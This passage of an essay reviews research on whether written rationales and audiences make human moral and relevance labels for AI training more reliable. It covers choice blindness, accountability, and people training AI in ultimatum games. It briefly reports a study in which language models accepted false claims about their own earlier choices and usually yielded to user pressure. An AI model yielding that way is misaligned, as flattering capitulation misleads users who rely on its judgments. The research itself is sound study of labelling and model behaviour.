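Liu counts the stricter rulings as an improvement because they follow the law, but a rater who labels the same story has no statute to follow. A moral judgment might rightly take into account that the man's wife was in labour, and writing reasons first seems to have made judges give that fact less weight. The experiment shows that writing reasons can reduce the effect of sympathy, which makes a moral label better only if the sympathy was a bias.

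### Do people know why they judged as they did?

Even if writing down reasons doesn't change a judgment, those reasons may not be what produced it. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people have little direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts their stockings experiment, in which people compared four identical pairs and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and people instead cited differences they believed they had seen between the stockings.

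Most later research follows the same plan. Researchers vary a feature, measure whether it changes people's judgments, and then check whether people mention it when they explain their judgments. If a feature has a large effect and nobody mentions it, the explanations are at least incomplete.

If the people in the stockings experiment looked at the pairs from left to right and the last pair seemed a little softer, then "it seemed softer" was a true account of their immediate reason, and they only didn't know why it seemed softer. *Introspection illusion*, an encyclopedia article, describes a related distinction by Nisbett and Wilson, who thought that people can observe the contents of their minds, such as feelings, but not the processes that connect them. By 2002 Wilson had conceded that their 1977 claims went too far. Commenting on a critical review by Newell and Shanks, Sher and Winkielman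 (2014) accept that evidence for unconscious influences is only as good as the questions researchers use to find out what people know, but they think the review understates the evidence.

In the nurse example, a rater can report feeling uneasy and thinking about pain relief, but may not be able to tell which caused the other.

### Moral principles that people follow but do not state

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) compared the principles that guide people's moral judgments with the principles people give as reasons. They wrote pairs of dilemmas that differed in one respect. In some pairs, a person caused a death by acting in one dilemma and by failing to act in the other. In other pairs, the harm was a means to a goal in one dilemma and a foreseen side effect in the other. For example, pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley to stop it uses his death as a means, whereas his death is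 a side effect if the trolley is diverted onto a track where he is standing. A third set of pairs varied whether the harm involved physical contact.

People judged harm more severely when it was caused by action rather than inaction, when it was a means to an end rather than a side effect, and when it involved physical contact. When they explained why they had judged two cases differently, they generally mentioned action and contact, but only about a third adequately explained the difference between a means and a side effect. If raters are similar, that distinction will affect a dataset's labels but seldom appear in its rationales. Researchers would therefore learn more about which principles matter to raters by varying the items than by reading the explanations.

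Judges' written reasons can also omit factors that affect their decisions. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, had 32 US federal judges spend 55 minutes on a realistic appeal from an international tribunal. They varied a weak precedent and some legally irrelevant characteristics of the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, but judges upheld one defendant's conviction at a rate 45 percentage points higher than the other's. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and other legal and policy considerations, but not the defendant's characteristics.

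If the measured difference is accurate, at least 45% of the judges would have ruled differently for the other defendant. The remaining judges may have given accurate legal reasons, but a reader couldn't tell from the opinions which judges were in which group. Spamann and Klöhn had only about 16 judges for each defendant, however, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a car accident case in a preregistered experiment and found no effect of sympathy. American judges may therefore be less open to such influences than the earlier result suggests.

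Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, studied how judges justify decisions affected by an improper influence. Their experiments with serving Chinese judges confirmed that factors outside the law could change decisions. The judges justified the biased decisions with techniques that looked like ordinary legal reasoning, such as interpreting a legal standard strategically, finding or denying that one event caused another, and drawing different conclusions from the same facts. Liu and Li conclude that their findings "cast doubt on reasoned elaboration as a guarantee of judicial transparency and trustworthiness".

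A rater who dislikes the nurse for an irrelevant reason could do the same without mentioning that reason, because the item offers respectable grounds for either verdict. A reviewer can test a stated reason by changing the item. If a rater condemns the lie because the family could have asked for better pain relief, the reviewer can add that the patient died before the family arrived. A changed verdict would suggest that the reason mattered, but an unchanged one would be harder to interpret, since the rater may have had a second reason that was sufficient by itself.

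### When people can find no reason

People sometimes keep a moral verdict after running out of reasons for it. Haidt, Björklund and Murphy called this moral dumbfounding in an unpublished study from 2000. They interviewed students about stories, including one in which a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, decide to have sex once. They use contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most students condemned them and cited dangers such as birth defects or emotional harm. When the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled these dangers out, many dropped the reason but kept the verdict, and some admitted they couldn't explain it. Haidt took such results as evidence that quick intuitions produce most moral judgments and that reasoning mainly serves to justify them afterwards.

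Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) replied that the students may have had reasons all along. Many of Royzman's participants did not believe the story's claim that nobody came to harm. Others thought breaking a moral rule was wrong whatever the consequences, which is also a reason. Once the researchers set aside everyone who doubted the story or endorsed such a rule, almost nobody remained dumbfounded.

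McHugh and colleagues have since defended the existence of moral dumbfounding. In 2017 they found it with several scenarios, counting people as dumbfounded if they admitted having no reason or could only repeat that the act was wrong. In 2020 they examined the principles that Royzman had accepted as reasons. Many people who endorsed a principle when the researchers presented it had not mentioned it themselves or did not apply it consistently to other cases. Endorsing a principle when it is presented is therefore weak evidence that it produced the verdict.

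The dispute is partly about what counts as having a reason. Royzman's objection applies to rationales too, since a rater who condemns the nurse because "the family will find out" may sincerely doubt that the secret will last, even if the item rules out discovery. But some raters will probably have a firm verdict and no reason they can give. If the text box is compulsory and reviewers reject "it's just wrong" as careless work, those raters will learn to invent a consequence. A box marked "I can't explain this one" would let them keep the label without making up a reason.

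### Defending a choice that one did not make

In choice blindness experiments, people give reasons that cannot have caused their choice. Johansson, Hall and colleagues introduced the method in 2005. Participants saw two photographs, pointed to the face they found more attractive, and explained their choice while holding the photograph. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. According to Wu, participants noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time. When they did not notice, they explained in detail why they preferred a face they had just rejected.

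Faces might be a special case, because people may see them as wholes and struggle to put a mismatch into words. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) therefore tried the method on shoppers who tasted jams and smelled teas. They detected no more than a third of the swaps.

In 2012 Hall, Johansson and Strandberg extended the method to moral opinions. They gave passers-by in Sweden a questionnaire asking how strongly they agreed with statements about moral principles or current issues. A hidden slip of paper then reversed the wording of two statements. Someone who had agreed that the state should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight crime would now find their mark beside the claim that this should be forbidden. The researchers asked people to read some of the statements aloud and explain their answers. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of the two reversals, and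 many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had marked minutes earlier.

Wu adapted the method to the comparisons that train chatbots. Fifty people on Prolific each read 20 pairs of AI answers and chose the better one in each pair. For ten of the pairs, they then had to write a justification on a page that showed only one answer, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Four times out of ten, it was the answer they had rejected. They could not look back at the pair, and the page did not show whether they had chosen answer A or B.

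Participants wrote that the answer was not the one they had chosen in only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants never objected. One participant had chosen an answer that explained the name "morning star" by the planet Venus. The page displayed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". Justifications of unnoticed swaps were about as long as justifications of real choices and took about as much time to write, so a reviewer could not have identified them by length or writing time.

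But the participants may have noticed more than 9% of the swaps. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the justification explicitly objected to it. Yet 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, including nine who never objected but described the trick afterwards. Paid workers may prefer to write something plausible than to report what looks like a website fault. Some participants also wrote justifications that described the answer they had originally chosen instead of the one on the screen. They had apparently remembered their real reasons without noticing the swap.

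Many preferences were probably weak as well. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. People more easily forget which of two similar answers they preferred than whether they approve of a lie to a grieving family. According to Wu, people in the Swedish experiment noticed between a third and a half of the reversals at the time, so moral opinions may be somewhat harder to swap, though they can still often be swapped.

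The experiment shows that if a wrong click or a software fault records the wrong label, a justification written afterwards will often support the error. Showing both answers and the recorded label beside the text box would probably help. The experiment does not show that 91% of labels are unreliable, since ordinary projects do not swap their raters' choices.

Wu also tested 15 language models released in 2024 and 2025 by calmly telling each one that it had preferred the other answer. Nine accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0% of trials. Some models were relying on their own written reasoning, which they could still see. When the models had recorded only a choice, without reasons, four accepted the false claim significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Social pressure was far more effective. The typical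 model gave in about 91% of the time when a user correctly stated its choice but called the other answer much better. Replacing human raters with these models would not have removed the problem, though newer models may do better.

Reasons given to defend one judgment can affect later ones. Wu cites experiments in which people who had received the wrong face preferred it in later choices, and others in which reversed political answers shifted voting intentions. If moral labelling works similarly, which is an inference, a rater who clicks "acceptable" by mistake and then defends the nurse's lie may judge the next lie more leniently. The rationale for that next label could then accurately describe what caused it.

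### What a rationale is still evidence of

A rationale can be informative even if it did not cause the label. A rater who mentions the patient's pain had noticed it and read the item properly by the time they finished, but they may have found it only after choosing the label, when they went back to look for something to write. A reviewer can infer much less from a missing detail, because people leave out considerations that affected them as well as ones they never noticed.

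Rationales can also reveal the misreadings and ambiguities that Harvey and colleagues describe, which are worth correcting even if they did not change the rater's label. When a participant praised the wrong answer about Lucifer, the justification showed that they could not tell a false statement about astronomy from a true one, even though they were not explaining a real choice.

A written rationale shows what a rater is willing to defend. Courts publish reasons partly so that losing parties can appeal bad arguments and later courts can hold judges to good ones, whether or not those arguments led to the original decision. A rater who writes "he lied to people who trusted him" has offered a principle that others can examine. A reviewer can ask whether the rater would also condemn a nurse who lies to keep a surprise party secret. If not, the principle needs an exception, and finding it may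 be more useful than knowing what first came to the rater's mind.

This willingness gives a reviewer only limited evidence, because many people in the Swedish experiment were ready to defend one moral position and, a few minutes later, its opposite. Asking raters to also give the best argument against their own label would show whether they can defend only one verdict on the nurse or could argue just as easily for the other.

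## How do moral judgments change when others will see them?

Most research on accountability concerns predictions, political opinions or ratings of people's work, but some experiments have tested moral judgments directly. They suggest that an audience can help people keep irrelevant feelings out of their judgments, but also that people often give the answer that will make a good impression.

### Anger that has nothing to do with the case

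Researchers can show that something irrelevant influenced a moral judgment, though they usually can't prove that the judgment is mistaken. *Sober Second Thought* (Lerner, Goldberg and Tetlock, 1998) showed such an influence from anger. Some participants watched a film clip of a bully beating up a teenager, while others watched a neutral clip. In what they believed was a separate study, participants then read about people whose negligence had injured someone, and judged how responsible those people were and how much punishment they deserved.

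Some participants were anonymous throughout, and others expected to justify their judgments. Among the anonymous participants, anger about the film led to harsher punishment of the negligent people. Those who expected to justify their judgments felt just as angry, but their punishments depended less on that anger and more on the facts of each case.

The negligent people had nothing to do with the bully, so anger at him was no reason to punish them more. Accountability therefore reduced a clear error, even though the cases had no established correct punishment. Participants also learned before seeing the film that they would be accountable, and telling people beforehand works best in other experiments.

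Raters may face a similar problem if the item about the nurse comes just after one about cruelty to a child. Having to justify the label might stop them from taking out their anger about the cruelty on the nurse. But a rater may also be angry at the nurse because he deceived people who trusted him, and weakening that anger would not obviously improve the label. A project can deal with leftover anger more easily by showing each rater the items in a different random order, so that the same item does not always follow the upsetting one.

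### Answering to a superior

Accountability is less helpful when people know what the audience values. In Brief, Dukerich and Doran (1991), participants resolved ethical dilemmas in management while answerable to a superior whose values they knew. They tended to follow the superior's values rather than their own. A superior who cares about honesty may well get an honest decision this way, but that decision is weak evidence of what the person who made it believes.

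Accountability can also restrain selfishness. Pitesa and Thau (2013) studied decisions in which people could benefit themselves while someone else bore the risk, as when an investment manager gambles with a client's money. People with more power were more likely to decide in their own favour, but less so if they had to account for how they made the decision. Raters, by contrast, gain nothing by excusing the nurse. Their self-interest lies in finishing quickly and getting paid.

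### What a verdict suggests about the person who gives it

Many experiments on audiences and moral judgment use sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save several people only by harming another. In the crying baby dilemma, villagers are hiding from enemy soldiers who will kill anyone they find. A baby starts to cry, and the only way to silence it is to smother it. Participants judge whether doing so is acceptable.

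Psychologists call "yes" the utilitarian answer, because utilitarianism judges actions by their consequences and smothering the baby saves more lives. They call "no" the deontological answer, because deontological theories hold that some acts are wrong even when they have better consequences. These terms describe only the answer, so a person may give the deontological one without holding any theory, because they could not bring themselves to kill a baby.

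Rom and Conway (2018), in *The strategic moral self*, investigated whether people know how such answers make them look. The detailed results are in Rom's 2017 dissertation, *Impression Formation and Impression Management*. Participants thought a student named Brad was warmer but less competent if he refused to smother the baby than if he agreed to. They also expected others to see them as warmer if they refused, even though they rated themselves about equally warm whichever answer they gave.

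In a second experiment, 373 people answered the dilemma, and about half of them imagined that someone had mistakenly heard they gave the opposite answer. This group expected that person to judge their warmth by the misreported answer. People evidently understand that others will draw conclusions about their character from their moral judgments.

### Adjusting the answer to the situation

People also seem to use this knowledge. Rom and Conway told 120 German students that a study measured either "logical reasoning ability" or "emotional competency". Students rated harm as more acceptable when told the study measured logic, averaging 4.74 on a scale from 1 (not acceptable) to 7 (acceptable), compared with 4.06 when told it measured emotional competency. They may have been trying to look logical or caring, but the description could also have changed how they thought about the dilemmas.

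To separate these possibilities, the researchers had 200 Americans imagine an interview for a scholarship they badly wanted. The foundation was looking for someone "skilled, ambitious, and a good thinker" or someone "good-natured, helpful, and a good listener". Participants considered a dilemma about a vaccine, in which harming someone would produce the best overall outcome. They indicated which answer they thought the interviewers expected, which answer they would give privately, and which they would give in the interview:

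| Average acceptance of harm (1 to 7) | Foundation values warmth | Foundation values competence |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the interviewers expect | 4.60 | 5.64 |
| Private answer | 5.28 | 5.16 |
| Answer given in the interview | 4.37 | 5.40 |

The two groups' interview answers differed by about one point, but their private answers did not differ significantly. Most of the adjustment came from people facing the foundation that valued warmth, whose interview answers were 0.91 points lower than their private ones. For people facing the other foundation, interview answers were 0.24 points higher.

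The experiment doesn't cleanly separate what people believe from what they say, because the interview was imaginary and the answers show only what people think they would say. Each participant also gave all three answers in a row, and being asked for a private and a public answer side by side may suggest that the two ought to differ. Even the "private" answers went to the researchers.

Jin and Peng (2021), in *The Effects of Social Perception on Moral Judgment*, made the interview more realistic. Chinese students prepared for a mock job interview, believing that their performance would determine part of their pay. The job was either receptionist at a mental health centre or restaurant manager. Other students thought the first called mainly for warmth and the second mainly for competence. Among 71 students, applicants for the manager job found sacrificing someone more acceptable than applicants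 for the receptionist job did (an average of 3.82 against 2.96 on a 7-point scale). In a second experiment, with 64 students and a single dilemma, the averages were 3.31 for manager applicants and 1.81 for receptionist applicants.

Jin and Peng found that students' beliefs about what the recruiter wanted statistically accounted for part of the difference. But students reported these beliefs after answering the dilemma, so some may have assumed the recruiter wanted the answer they had just given. The researchers also did not ask for private answers, so preparing for a caring job may have temporarily changed the students' actual views.

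A labelling project may send similar signals before raters read any items. Raters may be more willing to excuse a lie that did more good than harm if the project advertises for "rigorous, analytical thinkers" than if it advertises for "empathetic people". This is an inference, since these experiments did not study raters. A project could easily test it by showing each applicant one of the two wordings at random on the job's welcome page.

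### Does being watched make people more deontological?

The interview experiments gave people a strong hint about what the audience wanted. *Social observation increases deontological judgments in moral dilemmas* (Lee, Sul and Kim, 2018) tested observation without such a hint. Forty-eight Korean students judged 50 dilemmas on a computer. Half believed that two experimenters in a separate cubicle were following their answers on a second screen and writing them down because of a technical fault. The other half believed their answers were anonymous. In fact, nobody was watching either group.

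Students who thought they were being observed gave the deontological answer to 64% of the 20 dilemmas involving direct and serious bodily harm, compared with 52% for the other students. They also took longer to answer (3.2 seconds against 2.6) and were less confident. The two groups had answered similarly in a practice round before the supposed observation began. Lee and colleagues conclude that people who don't know what observers value try to appear warm, because warmth makes a good impression in most situations.

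A larger replication by Szumowska and colleagues in 2026 did not support this, according to *Social observation increases deontological judgments in moral dilemmas*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications. The reported statistics imply about 156 participants, more than three times as many as in the original. The main result in 2018 was that the effect of observation depended on the type of dilemma, but the replication did not find this (p = 0.768). This result alone does not rule out a small shift across all types of dilemma. *You can't judge me!* also found no influence on moral judgments when the observers were virtual characters, though people may care less about impressing a virtual character than a person.

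There is therefore little reason to expect raters to condemn the nurse's lie more often just because someone can see their labels. The evidence is stronger that people adjust their answers when they know what the audience is looking for.

### When the answers will train an AI

A rater's answers will also be used to train a machine. Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool of Washington University in St. Louis have studied how people behave when they know this. They use the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. People often reject offers they consider unfair, although someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero.

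In the first experiment in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), 213 people responded to 24 proposals for dividing $10, some supposedly from another person and some from an AI. About half of the participants learned that their choices would train an AI that they would meet in a later session. They rejected offers of $1 to $3 more often than the others did, but treated offers of $4 to $6 about the same. Participants received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them at most 15 cents.

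The result is harder to interpret because only the people training the AI saw a picture of a webcam in every round. Some of them may have rejected low offers because they felt watched. They are less likely to have done so to please the researchers, since online participants who learn a study's hypothesis do not seem to change their answers to fit it.

In a second experiment, people also rejected unfair offers more often when they were training an AI that only strangers would meet. Self-interest therefore doesn't seem to fully explain the rejections. It might still have played a part, since a player can give up money now so that the AI will offer more later, a strategy Kool describes in WashU's *TRIADS-funded group studies how AI changes human behavior*. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) found the same increase in rejections across five experiments in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*.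 People who had trained the AI kept rejecting unfair offers more often in a later session, even after the researchers had told them that no AI would learn from their choices.

In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), the AI learned to respond to offers instead of making them, which reversed the selfish strategy. Someone who expected to make offers to the AI later would profit by teaching it to accept unfair ones, yet participants rejected unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people relied more on intuition than deliberation. The result is good evidence against calculated selfishness, but people could also have rejected unfair offers because they deliberated and decided that a machine should insist on fairness.

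*Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) suggests that knowing an AI will learn from their choices may not be enough to change how people behave. Most participants agreed to let an AI learn from their choices, but most did not read how it would do so. Those who skipped this information behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. Because participants chose whether to read it, the readers may already have cared more about fairness. In a second experiment, a detailed explanation had about the same effect as a brief one.

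If raters behave like these players, a dataset could mix two kinds of label without anyone noticing. Raters who read the page about the project's purpose would be labelling with a future machine in mind, while those who skipped it would just be giving their opinion of the nurse.

### Changing preferences on purpose

Developers sometimes want to influence how people answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI on people's comparisons. The algorithm has to assume something about how people make those comparisons, and it will draw the wrong conclusions if the assumption is false. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to bring people's comparisons into line with the assumption rather than change the assumption.

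Participants learned the rules of a delivery game and then compared pairs of short routes. The vehicle loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. One way to compare routes is by partial return, the points earned along each route. Another is by regret, how many points a route falls short of the best possible play.

Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from its destination, so the best possible total is 50 − 6 = 44. Route A goes three moves in the wrong direction but collects two coins. Route B goes three moves in the right direction and collects none.

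| | Partial return | Best total still possible | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | −3 + 2 = −1 | −1 + 50 − 9 = 40 | 44 − 40 = 4 |
| Route B | −3 | −3 + 50 − 3 = 44 | 44 − 44 = 0 |

People who judge routes by partial return should prefer route A, and people who judge them by regret should prefer route B. The algorithm allows for some inconsistency by assuming that a person prefers the better route with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference between the two routes on the measure that person uses. Someone who judges by partial return would therefore choose A about 88% of the time (d = 2), and someone who judges by regret would choose B about 98% of the time (d = 4).

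In one experiment with 124 people, the screen displayed each route's partial return, its regret, or neither. People's choices moved toward whichever measure they saw, although nobody told them to use it. In an experiment with ten people per group, teaching people to calculate one of the measures also moved their choices toward it. When trained people played a different game, only those who had learned partial return still showed a significant effect. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game was too tiring. Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects in some settings but not others.

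Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aimed to change how people expressed their preferences without changing what they valued. They could distinguish the two because everyone had learned the same scoring rules. The nurse item has no such rules. A guideline to consider whether the family could have acted on the truth may remind raters of something they already care about, or it may replace their priorities with the project's, and the labels could look the same either way.

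### Is a public judgment less genuine than a private one?

Treiman and colleagues regard the extra rejections as a problem because they bias what an AI learns about people's preferences. They are clearly right if the AI is meant to predict which offers people accept in ordinary life. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues go further and cite these experiments as evidence that people sometimes override their own judgments to instil norms in an AI.

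But people who are training a machine may be judging how it should behave rather than what they would accept themselves. Someone might accept $2 because it is better than nothing, and still think that a machine that will deal with thousands of people shouldn't make such offers. If so, the extra rejections reflect a sincere and considered view, and the choices people make when no machine is learning would be the wrong ones to teach it.

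The more convincing reading depends on what caused the change. People have good reason to reconsider an answer that will affect how a machine treats strangers, but an interviewer's fondness for good listeners has no bearing on whether it is acceptable to harm one person to save others. People who adjust their answer to please the interviewer are hiding their view, unless they have come to believe the new answer.

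The ultimatum experiments do not show which of these happened. According to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, the researchers did not ask people about their motives, and Kool thinks some may have followed their natural tendency to reject unfair offers. People also kept rejecting low offers after the training ended, which fits poorly with a considered view about machines, since there was no longer a machine to teach. Treiman and colleagues attribute this to habit, but people might also have decided, after rejecting many low offers, that such offers were not worth taking from anyone.

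Private judgments are not necessarily better, however. In the anger experiment, it was the anonymous participants who let a film about a bully influence how they punished someone else. People also use moral judgments to tell one another what they will tolerate. A rater who would be ashamed to defend a verdict to the people it affects may not fully accept it. The rater may also be ashamed because the verdict is unpopular, and a dataset that leaves out unpopular views will exaggerate how much people agree.

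A project can avoid some of this uncertainty by asking some raters whether what the nurse did is acceptable, and others whether an AI system in the nurse's place should say the same thing to the family. A rater could reasonably forgive a tired nurse for a kind lie and still not want a hospital chatbot to tell one. If the project asks only about the nurse, raters who have the chatbot in mind may judge the chatbot instead.

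### What the experiments imply for a justification box

None of these experiments required people to write a reason for each moral judgment. Lerner and colleagues came closest, because their accountable participants expected to justify their decisions. Lee and colleagues only led people to believe their answers were visible. In the interview experiments, participants marked a point on a scale and did not have to defend it. The ultimatum players only accepted or rejected offers.

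If adding a justification box changes a project's moral labels, the writing itself may contribute little to the change. The page that introduces the box leads raters to expect a reader, and they may also infer from it what the people running the project want.

Rom and Conway varied people's reasons in one experiment, but they studied the effect on the reader. They showed 401 Americans Brad's answer to the crying baby dilemma with a short emotional or logical explanation. Averaged over both verdicts, Brad seemed warmer when his explanation was emotional (5.05 against 4.78 on a 7-point scale) and more competent when it was logical (5.01 against 4.74). His verdict had a much larger effect on his apparent warmth, which averaged 5.51 when he refused to harm the baby and 4.34 when he accepted doing so.

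A justification box thus gives raters a second way to make a good impression. A rater who thinks the nurse's lie was acceptable, but worries about seeming callous, could label it acceptable and write sympathetically about the family's grief. Without the box, the rater could look kinder only by changing the label. Requiring reasons might therefore keep some raters from abandoning unpopular labels, although none of these experiments tested this.

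Raters would then write their rationales partly to make a good impression, and reviewers might reward them for it. When Brad accepted the harm, he argued in both explanations that it made sense to save everybody. The emotional version mainly added that killing the baby would break his heart, so a reviewer who scored the reasoning in the two versions differently would be grading their tone.

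## Do labels become more reliable when annotators must give a rationale?

The most direct test of this question concerned web searches, not morality. *Why Is That Relevant?* (McDonnell, Lease and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, judged whether web pages were relevant to particular searches. Researchers use such labels to test search engines. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020) describes the same experiment in more detail and discusses possible explanations for the results.

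### Judging web pages with and without a rationale

Workers read what someone was searching for, such as the homepage of a particular radio programme. They then opened a page and chose one of four labels, from "definitely not relevant" to "definitely relevant". In one version of the task, that was all they did, while in another they also had to copy two or three sentences from the page that supported their label. About 10% of the time, they instead typed a fixed sentence saying that the text didn't help, perhaps because the page was mostly pictures.

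The researchers collected five labels for each of 700 pages in both versions. A third version, in which workers reviewed one another's labels, brought the total to 10,500 labels. Assessors for TREC, a long-running series of search engine tests, had already judged the pages, and their judgments served as the answer key. They had judged 54% of the pages relevant, so a worker who always answered "relevant" would have scored 54%.

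| | Label only | Label and rationale |
|---|---|---|
| One worker matches the key (relevant or not) | 65% | 80% |
| One worker matches the key (three levels of relevance) | 47% | 64% |
| Majority of five workers matches the key (relevant or not) | 84% | 92% |
| Agreement between workers (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.61 | 0.79 |

The researchers ignored what workers had copied when they calculated these figures, so merely requiring a rationale went along with much better labels.

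The figures are not quite consistent, though. A kappa of 0.61 means that two workers disagreed about a page at most 19.5% of the time. Taking a majority of five helps most when the workers split three to two in favour of the right answer. The vote then raises accuracy by 40 points, from 60% to 100%, while six of the ten pairs of workers disagree. The gain can therefore be at most two thirds of the rate of disagreement, or 13 points. A simple majority could reach at most 78%, below the reported 84%. The same calculation for the version with rationales gives at most 87%, below the reported 92%. Perhaps the researchers calculated some figures from different sets of labels. Every measure favours the version with rationales, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

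A pilot study with 70 pages had shown the same pattern, but with a different answer key. The workers agreed with one another and with one of the researchers but not with the key, and nobody could find out why. McDonnell and colleagues switched to another set of pages. They suspect they could have explained the disagreement if the assessors who wrote the key had recorded their reasons.

### What caused the improvement?

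Before running their experiment, McDonnell and colleagues suggested two reasons why requiring rationales might improve labels. Workers who have to support a label may think about it more carefully. They may also be less tempted to cheat, because inventing a plausible rationale for a random answer takes about as much work as doing the task, and because someone could easily check the rationale. The second reason is a form of accountability, since it depends on workers expecting someone to read what they write.

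A third possibility is that careless workers left. Suppose that 30 careful workers are right 90% of the time, 50 careless ones guess and are right half the time, and everyone labels the same number of pages. Overall accuracy is (30 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.5) / 80 = 65%. If 40 of the careless workers leave because copying sentences annoys them, accuracy rises to (30 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.5) / 40 = 80%. This would reproduce the reported improvement even if nobody tried harder.

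The experiment can't rule this out. Both versions paid five cents a page, and Kutlu and colleagues acknowledge that workers who expected the rationale to take longer may have avoided the task, abandoned it or rushed. They found that the version with rationales had not attracted substantially more experienced workers, meaning those who labelled at least 20 pages. Accuracy was higher with rationales both for experienced workers (78.5% against 63%) and for the rest (74.7% against 61.5%). But the researchers had lost some data by then and could use only 43% of the labels. Experience is also a poor measure of care, since someone can label many pages carelessly.

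On average, 415 workers took part in each version, but about 33 of them, the 8% who labelled at least 20 pages, supplied roughly half of the labels. A few unusually good or bad workers in this group could also have noticeably changed a version's accuracy.

To separate the explanations, researchers would have to assign workers to a version at random, pay them for the extra time and record who quits. Adding a group whose rationales nobody reads would help isolate the effect of accountability.

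The type of task may matter as much as any of this. A relevant page contains a passage that shows it is relevant, and finding that passage is most of the worker's task. The item about the nurse is only three sentences long, so a rater who has read it has no more evidence to find. Any benefit from making people search for evidence would therefore probably be smaller for short moral scenarios, although this is an inference.

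Copying a passage also justifies "relevant" better than "not relevant", because one sentence can prove that a page is relevant but no excerpt can prove that the rest of the page is not. Kutlu and colleagues considered dropping the requirement for irrelevant pages, but they worried that workers would then choose "not relevant" to avoid the work. A moral labelling project that asks for reasons only when raters condemn an action gives them the same incentive to approve of it.

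Other experiments have been less encouraging. According to Kutlu and colleagues, Joseph Chang and colleagues found in 2017 that asking for written justifications did not by itself make image labels more accurate. In 2016 Drapeau and colleagues had workers justify their answers and then reconsider them after reading an argument for the opposite answer. This generally improved accuracy, but spending the same money on more labels worked better. Both studies used free text instead of copied passages, which may partly explain the difference.

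### Using overlap between rationales to remove labels

Requiring rationales seemed to help even when nobody used them. The researchers also tried using them to discard doubtful labels. They reasoned that careful workers would tend to copy similar passages, so a rationale unlike all the others might indicate a bad label.

One way to measure similarity is to apply the overlap measure for ticked principles to words: the number of different words that two rationales share, divided by the number in either. Suppose three raters label the nurse item and each copies some supporting words:

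| Rater | Words copied | Different words |
|---|---|---|
| A | the nurse tells them that he slept peacefully | 8 |
| B | but the nurse tells them that he slept peacefully | 9 |
| C | whether he was in pain during the night | 8 |

A and B share eight of nine words, an overlap of 0.89. A and C share only "he" and "the" out of 14 words, an overlap of 0.14, and B and C share the same two out of 15, an overlap of 0.13. The more successful of the two filters rounds the item's highest overlap down to the nearest tenth, here 0.8, and keeps every label whose rationale overlaps at least that much with another. It therefore keeps A and B and drops C. The published results use a different measure, based on matching strings of characters, but Kutlu and colleagues report that counting shared words or phrases gave similar results.

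With this filter, the accuracy of the majority label rose from 92% to 96%, or from 84% to 91% with three levels of relevance. But in a 2018 follow-up study, Kutlu and other researchers found that the same kind of filtering made labels less accurate, so the filter may have worked only for these pages and workers.

The filter also works badly when two workers type the fixed sentence saying that the text didn't help. Their rationales are identical, so the required overlap becomes 1, and the filter discards everyone who copied a real passage unless two of them copied exactly the same words.

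Using the filter on moral labels would be even riskier. Rater C may have called the lie wrong because the patient's pain matters most, a good reason that the other two did not mention. Removing unusual rationales could therefore hide serious minority views. The filter would also keep A and B even if they had reached opposite verdicts.

### Letting a second worker check the first

In the third version of the task, one worker labelled a page and copied a passage as the rationale, and other workers reviewed both. The reviewers read that "Tom" had judged the page for "Alice". They saw Tom's label and passage, decided whether they agreed, and explained their decision in their own words.

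One label plus one review matched the answer key 85% of the time. Pooling five labels from workers who gave no rationale was about as accurate, at 84% or 86% depending on how the researchers combined them. One worker and four reviewers together reached 96%.

In the pilot study, one worker labelled a page "definitely not relevant" to Alice's search for a dog to adopt, but quoted a passage about dogs that needed new homes. The reviewer noticed the contradiction and changed the label to "definitely relevant". The rationale exposed what was probably a wrong click, whereas participants in Wu's experiment often wrote reasons that supported an answer they had not chosen. Perhaps having to quote the page makes it harder for workers to support a wrong label by accident.

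Kutlu and colleagues also report that reviewers corrected 82% of the wrong labels and never changed a right one to a wrong one. Since 78% of the first labels were right, this would make the reviewers right 96% of the time. That matches the figure for one worker and four reviewers combined, so the result probably describes the reviewers' joint verdict rather than a single reviewer's performance.

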